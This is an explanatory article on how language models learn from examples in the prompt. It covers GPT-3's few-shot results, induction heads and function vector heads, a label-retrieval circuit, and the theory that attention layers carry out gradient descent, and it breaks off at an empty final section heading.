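# How language models learn from examples in the prompt: induction heads, gradient descent and their critics

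## GPT-3's few-shot results and the question they left open

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. In-context learning is an improvement in those predictions that comes from the prompt, the text a user supplies, without any change to the weights. For example, a model will often translate a word better if the prompt first gives a few other words with their translations. Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network during this process and whether "learning" is the right word for it.

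The subject owes its prominence to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that the company OpenAI presented in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set it against the usual practice of the time, fine-tuning, in which developers take a trained model and adjust its weights on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of a single task. They made no such adjustments to GPT-3. Every task reached the model as text. One of the tasks was to strip stray symbols out of a word, and a prompt for it might look like this:

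```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
g!a.r/d e-n = garden
w,i.n!d/o w = window
p.l/a!n e,t =
```

The first line describes the task. The two completed lines are demonstrations, and the unfinished last line is the test input, which the model should continue with "planet". The same prompt with no demonstrations would be zero-shot, and with only one it would be one-shot. Few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 experiments usually held between ten and a hundred demonstrations, limited by the 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model could take in at once.

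On symbol removal, GPT-3 restored 8.26% of the words zero-shot, 45.4% one-shot and 67.2% few-shot, though the paper's running text gives the last figure as 66.9%. Later models score far higher, but the pattern is still instructive because other tasks did not share it. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. A demonstration about one fact cannot supply the answer to a question about another, so most of this performance must have come from training. On the Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 already scored high zero-shot, and demonstrations did not improve its score.

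GPT-3 could hardly do the symbol-removal task without demonstrations, and the strings used in it are unlikely to be common in ordinary writing. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote that the model "really does appear to learn" at test time, though they added that they could not be certain. In their discussion of limitations, they said it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" when it read the demonstrations or recognised tasks it had met in training. They placed tasks on a spectrum between these two possibilities. Unscrambling words might lie near the learning end, whereas the ability to translate must have come from the training text. They explained in an early footnote that their terms, including "in-context learning", were meant to be neutral between the two.

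### How the title travelled

The warning is easy to miss in a footnote and a paragraph on limitations. It is absent from the title and abstract, which were all that OpenAI's announcement page of May 2020 gave readers. In OpenAI's press statement for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Dario Amodei described few-shot learning as "a new capability" that had "emerged" from the model. Journalists took the title literally. Route Fifty's *A language generation program's ability to write articles, produce code* (2020) told readers that GPT-3 could "learn from just one example". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection that Annette Zimmermann edited in July 2020, saw "hints of general intelligence" and cited the model's ability to learn tasks on the fly. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much", as quoted in MIT Technology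 Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*.

A more specific objection came within days of the paper, from a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist (2020). On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3's score rose between zero demonstrations and one and then stayed almost flat, whereas progressive learning should have kept raising it. The arithmetic tests were odder, because Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty worked sums before the one it had to solve. If the model had already learned addition in training, a handful of sums should have been enough to show that addition was wanted, and it is hard to say what the fiftieth would clarify that the first forty-nine had not. Nostalgebraist guessed that Brown and colleagues were distinguishing the ability to do a task, which comes from training, from the awareness that the task is wanted, which comes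 from the prompt.

That argument assumes that the model uses its demonstrations about as efficiently as a careful reader would. A network that shifts its predictions only slightly with each demonstration could keep improving up to the fiftieth even if it were only identifying a familiar task. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned something new, and a flat score doesn't rule it out, since a single demonstration may be enough to teach a simple new rule. Nostalgebraist was more impressed by an experiment that the paper covered only briefly, in which GPT-3 read a definition of an invented noun, "farduddle", and wrote a passable sentence with it. Brown and colleagues had tried only six such cases.

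Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, invented a language called Roish for her contribution to Zimmermann's collection and found that the model could continue the pattern. She asked whether it was generalising to a new task or combining things it had already seen, and had begun to doubt that the two are easy to distinguish. The model's behaviour alone does not answer her question, which is one reason researchers began studying the network's internals.

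### What happens when a model reads a prompt

GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers (96 in GPT-3). The model assigns each token in the prompt a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors up through the stack. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which both add their results to the existing vector at each position. The vector at the end of the prompt therefore gradually accumulates the information used to predict the next token.

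Attention moves information from one position to another. The units that do this are attention heads, of which GPT-3 has 96 in every layer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights and so obtains three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*. The product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns these products into positive shares that add up to one:

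*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions *m* up to *i*. The head multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more matrix, and adds the output to the vector at *i*. In the symbol-removal prompt, a head at the final equals sign might give nearly all its attention to the answers after the earlier equals signs, bringing information about them to the place where the new answer has to begin.

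The feed-forward step, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Information from the demonstrations can therefore reach the answer only through attention heads, though the MLPs may process it substantially before and after.

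After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. One complete run from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass.

During training, gradient descent changes every weight slightly after each forward pass, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A few-shot prompt triggers only forward passes. The demonstrations change the vectors that flow through the network but not the weights that process them, so their effect is gone if the next prompt omits them.

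### Two ways of measuring it

The GPT-3 results were measured by few-shot accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. Any competent language model improves this way because it has more context to go on, and measuring the improvement doesn't require choosing particular tasks. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They acknowledged that these positions were somewhat arbitrary, but a text's language and type are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th was near the end of the 512 tokens that their models could read.

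Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, named this quantity token-loss difference. They subtract the later loss from the earlier one, so a higher number means more in-context learning; Olsson and colleagues had subtracted in the opposite order. A value of 0.4 nats means that the correct token's probability is typically about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

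A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Much of the gain in ordinary text comes from repetition. Once an unusual surname has appeared in a story, a model that can copy will easily predict its later syllables when the name recurs, and so will score well on token-loss difference. Copying helps little when a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends on Brazil, because the word "Brasília" does not appear in the prompt. Conversely, a model might handle such lists very well and gain almost nothing in token-loss difference, since few pages of ordinary writing resemble them.

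The two measures also treat prior ability differently. Token-loss difference measures only a gain, while few-shot accuracy includes whatever the model could already do without demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA and 67.2% on symbol removal in the few-shot setting, but demonstrations added about 7 percentage points to the TriviaQA score and about 59 to the other. Using few-shot accuracy to measure in-context learning therefore requires subtracting the zero-shot score, and even then part of the gain may come from the model having seen what format the answer should take.

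Yin and Steinhardt showed that the distinction matters in practice. They ablated, or disabled, selected attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt, and token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary texts. Removing one set of heads cut few-shot accuracy sharply but had little effect on token-loss difference. Removing a different set had roughly the opposite effect in all but the smallest models, although the contrast in token-loss difference shrank as the models grew. Two laboratories could therefore run sound experiments on "in-context learning" and identify different parts of the network as its source if they used different measures.

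The choice of measure also matters for the claim, still repeated, that in-context learning appears only in very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book on language-model agents from October 2026, says that "a new kind of learning" arrives beyond hundreds of billions of parameters, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, list in-context learning among the phenomena that smaller models lack. The claim is wrong if in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues found a value of roughly 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes, and only single-layer models fell well short of it. Few-shot accuracy does improve greatly with scale, as Brown and colleagues reported, but Yin and Steinhardt studied it in models that were all at least twenty times smaller than GPT-3.

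### Components, algorithms and the word "learning"

Explanations of in-context learning often answer different questions, even when they look like rivals. Some researchers try to identify which components are responsible by disabling parts of the network and recording what it can no longer do. Others look for the algorithm those components carry out, meaning a step-by-step procedure that gives the same outputs as the model on prompts that weren't used to devise it. A third question is whether the result should be called learning, which depends on how much of the task was already in the weights before the prompt arrived. A full list of the important attention heads would be compatible with several algorithms. Even proof that a network runs a textbook learning algorithm in its forward pass would not show whether it can learn a mapping unlike any in its training, because the procedure might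 work only on the kinds of task the network was trained on.

The main candidates for the components responsible for in-context learning are two kinds of attention heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Function vector heads produce output that contains a compact representation of the task shown in the demonstrations. The best-known proposal about the algorithm is that the forward pass performs something equivalent to gradient descent, fitting a small internal model to the demonstrations, but critics doubt that language models trained on ordinary text do this. A Bayesian alternative is that the model infers from the prompt which of the tasks in its training data is under way.

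That last idea is close to task recognition, the view that demonstrations mostly identify a task the model already knows. The alternative is task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from the paired inputs and answers. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) gave task recognition a theoretical basis in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They analysed a model whose training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and concluded that in-context learning in that setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

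Theorists had not settled the question by November 2026. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a setting where each task is a mathematical function and the training data contain a limited number of them. The best strategy for the training objective is then pure recognition, which means treating every new prompt as one of the training tasks and applying that task. Yet the learner in the study, a kernel machine, which is simpler than a transformer, goes through a phase in which it nearly recovers a task that was not in its training set. Its answers drift back towards the nearest training task only in a later phase.

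## Attention heads that copy patterns and carry tasks

The induction head is the best understood of the components that researchers have linked to in-context learning. It depends on a helper in an earlier layer, and Olsson and colleagues illustrated its effects with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name "Mrs Dursley" keeps recurring. Suppose a model has read the name once and now reaches "Mrs" again. With "Dursley" simplified to a single token, the circuit works like this:

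1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and copies information about "Mrs" into the vector at "Dursley". That vector now records both the token and its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs" and compares it with the key at every earlier position. These keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" matches.
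3. The softmax gives that position most of the head's attention. The head copies the identity of the token there and raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

The match depends only on which token preceded which in the prompt, so the circuit also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. It can also make predictions worse. When the novel later mentions a Mrs Potter, models were worse at predicting "Potter" after they had formed induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

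Tracing the wiring like this is practical only in very small models. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head must show prefix matching, where it attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. It must also show copying, where its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens rule out heads that attend to any earlier word likely to come next in ordinary English. Real heads meet both conditions to varying degrees, and the definition does not specify the mechanism. In GPT-2, for instance, the earlier head seems to pass on the position of the first "Mrs", and the induction head then attends one position further along.

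In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well the textbook description fits a two-layer model. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. For the first head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of what the model lost without that head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well added another 10%. Even in this tiny model, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained.

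### From exact copies to approximate ones

The "Mrs Dursley" circuit follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. This rule cannot explain how a model translates a sentence or classifies a word it has not yet seen in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a "fuzzy" version, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* and B\* only have to resemble A and B in the model's internal representation. Their central hypothesis was that heads following this looser rule account for most in-context learning in large models.

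In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines in the same category. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head based on random tokens, which suggests that a single head can do both exact and approximate matching.

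The examples are few, however, and some are less convincing than others. The translation head scored only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process the translation head's output further. If so, the head finds the relevant word, but other components do much of the translating.

### A sudden change early in training

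Olsson and colleagues gathered broader evidence by examining 34 transformers, with between one and 40 layers, at successive stages of training. The token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads and a visible bump in the training loss appeared in the same window. For the large models, all this happened within the first 1 or 2% of training.

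The single-layer models never made this jump. They also formed no induction heads, because the key at "Dursley" can contain information about "Mrs" only if a head in an earlier layer has put it there. But models with one layer differ from deeper ones in many ways, and the jump and the induction heads could appear together for another reason. Perhaps layers begin to build on each other's output in general at this point, and induction heads are only one of several results.

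To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

*k*′ⱼ = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets the proportion *s*, between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. Matching on the preceding token is therefore enough to produce the jump in small models, though larger models may later develop other mechanisms.

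Ablation provided the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues disabled individual heads in small models throughout training, more than 50,000 times in all. In models with attention but no MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the difference, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from copying. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where the contributions of separate heads can't simply be summed. Ablating the large models in full would have taken too much compute, and Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training.

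"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium for small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational for large models. The paper measures in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, but it also notes that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. An explanation of the loss difference could therefore be correct and still miss much of what large models do better.

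In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer. They found that just three adjustable quantities make up an induction head and proved that, when only those three can change, the training time needed grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context.

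### Heads that carry a task

The ablations measured token-loss difference, so they did not show what drives few-shot accuracy. In 2023, groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel separately found a rival candidate, a vector taken from inside a model that could replace the demonstrations. Adding this "function vector" to the model makes it perform a task that the prompt does not show. Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads.

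Their method for finding function vector heads, which they took from Todd's group, is easiest to follow with countries and capitals. The model first reads many prompts with ten correct pairs each, and the researchers record a head's average output. They then shuffle the capitals so that the demonstrations no longer show the relation, and the model's answers get worse. Finally, they substitute the recorded average for the head's output on the shuffled prompt and measure how far the correct answer recovers:

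*S*(*a*) = *f*(*p̃* | *a* := *ā*)[*y*] − *f*(*p̃*)[*y*]

In this formula, *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *a* is the head's output, *ā* is its average on intact prompts, and *f*(…)[*y*] is the model's output for the correct answer *y*. A head that scores well across many tasks must carry information about which task the model is doing, because the shuffled prompt no longer provides that information. When Yin and Steinhardt added the combined output of the top heads to the network, most models regained most of the accuracy they had lost from shuffling.

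They used 26 of their 45 tasks to score the heads and kept the rest for the ablation tests. The top 2% of heads on the function vector score and the top 2% on an induction score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated: a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

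That correlation can distort the results of an ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier researchers had found. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they instead removed function vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply, and the gap between the effects of the two removals widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy. Token-loss difference, however, generally depended more on the induction heads.

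The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this bias but does not remove it. Still, the bias cannot explain why the induction heads that remained after the exclusion had so little effect on few-shot accuracy.

Some function vector heads may develop from induction heads. In training snapshots of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads were strong. Many function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other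 direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism, though some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Suppressing induction heads during training would test this idea, but Yin and Steinhardt left that to future work.

### When removing induction heads is fatal

A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders and built sequences that repeated each order many times. A token can have a different successor in each order, so a model has to work out which order is in progress. Disabling every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above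 chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Both findings can be true because the tasks are different. In these sequences, the next token has always appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model only has to find the right occurrence. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that the prompt does not contain. Saanum and colleagues also did not exclude induction heads with high function vector scores from their ablations, so removing heads that do both jobs may have caused some of the damage. They showed that induction heads are essential for predicting repeated patterns, but these heads could still play only a minor role in other kinds of few-shot tasks.

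Their experiment also showed that induction can be more selective than the "Mrs Dursley" example suggests. Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, gradually came to attend to the successor from the correct order. This selectivity came largely from what earlier heads had written into the vectors. When the researchers disabled a single head that passed forward information about preceding tokens, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but could hardly distinguish the right one from the wrong ones.

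### A circuit for invented labels

The most detailed account so far concerns a task in which the labels mean nothing. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models up to twelve labelled sentences in prompts like this:

```
The train was late and freezing -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
Nobody answered my complaint ->
```

Training cannot have taught a model that "foo" goes with pleasant experiences, so the model has to get the pairing from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and worked out most of the details in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

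They describe each label token as a slot in a memory. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of the preceding sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the vector at the label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the class of the test input with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels whose classes match. In attention terms, the stored class acts as the key and the label's identity as the value.

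Gao and Gao measured the effects of keys and values separately by altering a prompt and transplanting the resulting keys or values into a run on the original. They first swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout. For the eight sharpest readers, transplanting the values moved the margin 2.16 nats towards the other label, while transplanting the keys moved it 0.56 nats the opposite way. They then kept the labels but replaced a sentence with one of the other class. Transplanting the keys now lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, and transplanting the values hardly changed it. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the result depends on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

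The readers work as a group. Disabling twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, compared with a change of 0.02 for twenty random heads from the same layers, but disabling any single reader lowered it by no more than 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute the small effect of disabling one reader to the limited influence that any one head can have on the final logits. That cannot be the whole reason, because amplifying three readers did not make up for the loss of the other seventeen.

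A model also needs a way to avoid reading from the memory, since most text contains no demonstrations. The softmax forces every head to attend to something, and idle readers attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has occurred before, and they contribute to a signal, which Gao and Gao call the gate, that draws the readers' attention away from that token. With one demonstration per class, the model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time; with two it managed 60 to 80%, and with six 96%. When Gao and Gao disabled the detectors and added the signal artificially to prompts whose labels never repeated, one strong reader's attention to the first token dropped from 91% to 37%, and the margin rose by 0.58 nats. Only a quarter to a third of that rise came through the readers' queries, and they could not trace the rest.

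They also trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a gate would develop. The gate appeared only when the training data made copying a label useless unless some label had repeated. This supports the idea that the gate stops a model from retrieving labels when there is no consistent pairing to use.

Another 24 heads counter recency bias by lowering the logit of the label that came last. Disabling them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Without them, the model favoured whichever label was most recent, so these heads reduce its confidence somewhat but make its answers depend less on the order of the demonstrations.

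To test whether they had found enough of the network, Gao and Gao kept 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads at the final position and replaced the outputs of the rest there. The margin on invented labels was higher than in the intact model. The label positions ran normally throughout, so the test confirms the account of how the model reads its memory but provides little evidence about how the model writes to it.

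The main analysis covers two-class prompts with short sentences. The equation Gao and Gao fitted to the readers' attention failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but disabling the repeat detectors reduced the margin in the expected way only in Qwen3-4B. With real words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, about half of the margin came from the words' meanings and lay outside the circuit.

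### How much of the fuzzy version survives

Gao and Gao call the reader heads induction heads that match on a class, and the resemblance is close. The writer heads record at the label's position what came before it, roughly as the previous-token head does for "Dursley". The reader heads then match and copy. This follows the fuzzy rule, where A\* and A are similar because they are two sentences of the same class, and B is the label. Gao and Gao intervened at each step, which makes their evidence much stronger than a few striking attention patterns.

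But Olsson and colleagues had also argued that the same heads copy random sequences and do the abstract matching. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, the sixteen heads that scored highest on a standard induction test hindered the computation, although it had the form of induction. They kept readers in the middle layers attending to the first token, and removing the sixteen heads raised the margin by about a nat.

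A head that matches on a class also relies heavily on the rest of the network, which must first recognise, for example, that a sentence is a complaint. The circuit could attach a new label only to a distinction that the model already represented. The models never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether a count was odd or even, however many demonstrations they were given, and Gao and Gao found no simple internal representation of these distinctions. When they wrote the missing information into the vectors by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

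The readers also copy only labels that are in the prompt, so function vector heads remain the better candidate for tasks such as naming capitals. Gao and Gao did not measure token-loss difference, so the claim that approximate induction produces most of it in large models still rests on the correlations from 2022. They conclude that in-context learning is retrieval for labelled sentences, and they found no step that resembles a gradient update.

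## Gradient descent inside the forward pass

The proposal that a transformer runs gradient descent while it reads a prompt comes mostly from experiments with numbers rather than text. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments by defining in-context learning for a function class, a set of functions of one kind. The experimenter draws a function *f* at random from the class, draws random inputs, and gives the model the prompt *x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), …, *x*ₖ, *f*(*x*ₖ), *z*, where *z* is the test input. The model learns the class in context, up to error ε, if its average error in predicting *f*(*z*) over many such prompts is at most ε.

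Their main case was linear functions of 20 numbers, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, where *w* is a list of 20 weights. They trained a small transformer from scratch only on prompts demonstrating such functions, with a new *w* for each prompt. They scored it by squared error divided by 20, so a model that always answered zero would score about 1. The trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data, makes no error once it has 20 demonstrations, which are just enough to determine the 20 weights.

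Garg and colleagues considered whether the model had memorised the weight vectors from training and picked the one that best fitted the prompt. They calculated that even the best of the roughly 32 million vectors it had seen would give an error of around 0.2, over 300 times what the model achieved, because random vectors in 20 dimensions are rarely close together. They also trained a model on only 10,000 different vectors. The best of these would give an error of about 0.5, yet this second model did nearly as well as the first. It must therefore have been computing an answer from the demonstrations, but the experiment did not show how.

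### A gradient step built from attention

One answer came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Suppose we want to fit a linear function to *N* demonstrations. The squared loss is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights to

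*w*′ = *w* − (η/*N*) Σᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

If the weights start at zero, *w*′ is (η/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the prediction for the test input is

*w*′ · *z* = (η/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *z*)

Linear self-attention omits the softmax and weights each value by the dot product of its key and the query. The weight matrices can be chosen so that each demonstration's key is its input *x*ᵢ, its value is its answer *y*ᵢ, and the query is *z*. If the head's last matrix then multiplies the weighted sum by η/*N*, the output is exactly the formula above.

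In a simple example, the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, and the test input is 3. Gradient descent from a weight of 0 begins with errors of −2 and −4, so the gradient is ½(−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5. A learning rate of 0.2 moves the weight to 1, which predicts 3. The attention layer makes the same prediction without computing a weight, since (0.2/2)(2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. At a learning rate of 0.4, both methods give 6, the correct answer.

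Further layers can take further steps. In the full construction, the layer also subtracts the fitted function's current prediction from each demonstration's answer. At a learning rate of 0.2, the answers 2 and 4 are replaced by the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind adds (0.2/2)(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, the same result as two ordinary gradient steps.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained one-layer linear models on random regression tasks and compared them with the construction on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions were nearly identical. After a rescaling that does not affect what the layer computes, the learned weight matrices also matched the constructed ones.

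The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent outside the training distribution. The learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so it cannot adapt to the prompt. In the example, a rate of 0.4 was perfect only for those inputs. Given (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same layer would answer 12 instead of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues made the inputs larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent with its tuned rate both quickly became less accurate. Models with several layers that did not share weights matched gradient descent less closely far from the training range. The model that Garg and colleagues trained stayed accurate when they doubled the test input or shrank it sixteenfold, but beyond that its errors slowly grew. Exact least squares would have been unaffected, so this model, too, had learned a procedure suited to the inputs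 it was trained on.

### Mesa-optimizers and copying

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for learned models that themselves run an optimisation process. Ordinary training adjusts the transformer's weights over many tasks, and the forward pass then fits a small linear model to the demonstrations of one task.

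The construction needs each demonstration's input and answer in the same vector, but a prompt normally presents them as separate tokens. An earlier layer must therefore bring them together, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models on separate tokens and found that the models matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the models reached that performance, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer had learned to copy it. On this view, an induction head is a special case of gradient descent in context.

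The sum Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *z*) copies each answer in proportion to how well its input matches the test input. Gao and Gao described roughly this in language models and called it retrieval. A single gradient step from zero is the same computation as this similarity-weighted copy, so evidence for one also supports the other. The two descriptions differ only when a later layer works on the errors left by an earlier one.

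Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms. Their findings came from small transformers and simple regression problems, however, and they expected these findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process". Models with softmax attention also learned the tasks, but matched the construction less closely.

### Other learning algorithms

A network can run a learning algorithm other than gradient descent. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of several textbook methods on linear functions of eight numbers. A 16-layer model agreed closely with ordinary least squares and much less well with a single gradient step. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions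 matched the one with the smallest weights, which is also the conventional least-squares solution. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, the model's predictions moved to those of ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The best-fitting penalty was the statistically optimal one for that amount of noise.

The algorithm a model resembled depended on its depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small probe networks to read quantities out of the deep models' internal vectors. The sum Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the fitted weights around layer 12, which is the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. A successful probe shows that the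 information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Agreement with least squares cannot identify the algorithm, because gradient descent arrives at the least-squares answer too if it runs for long enough. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, therefore looked at the route. They read a prediction out of every layer of a 12-layer model and compared its progress with gradient descent and with iterative Newton's method. The latter is a second-order method, meaning that it takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. It improves an estimate *M* of the inverse of *S* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ by the rule

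*M*′ = 2*M* − *MSM*

and obtains the weights by multiplying *M* by Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent at a rate of 0.2 gives the weights 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the distance to 2 each time. Newton's method, if it also starts from a weight of 1, gives 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992.

From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer of the transformer made as much progress as roughly three iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some individual layers. The gap was clearest on data that varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge on this data, while the transformer did about as well as on ordinary data.

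Another second-order method fitted the model's behavior about as well as Newton's method, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that the model uses Newton's method specifically. Their findings also differ less from those of von Oswald's group than they appear to. In that group's multi-layer experiments, trained models outperformed plain gradient descent and matched a variant that corrects for curvature by transforming the inputs. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent is as fast as second-order methods. The claim that transformers use plain gradient descent is well supported only for single layers of linear attention. The broader claim that transformers trained on regression learn a regression algorithm has much stronger support.

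### Implicit fine-tuning in language models

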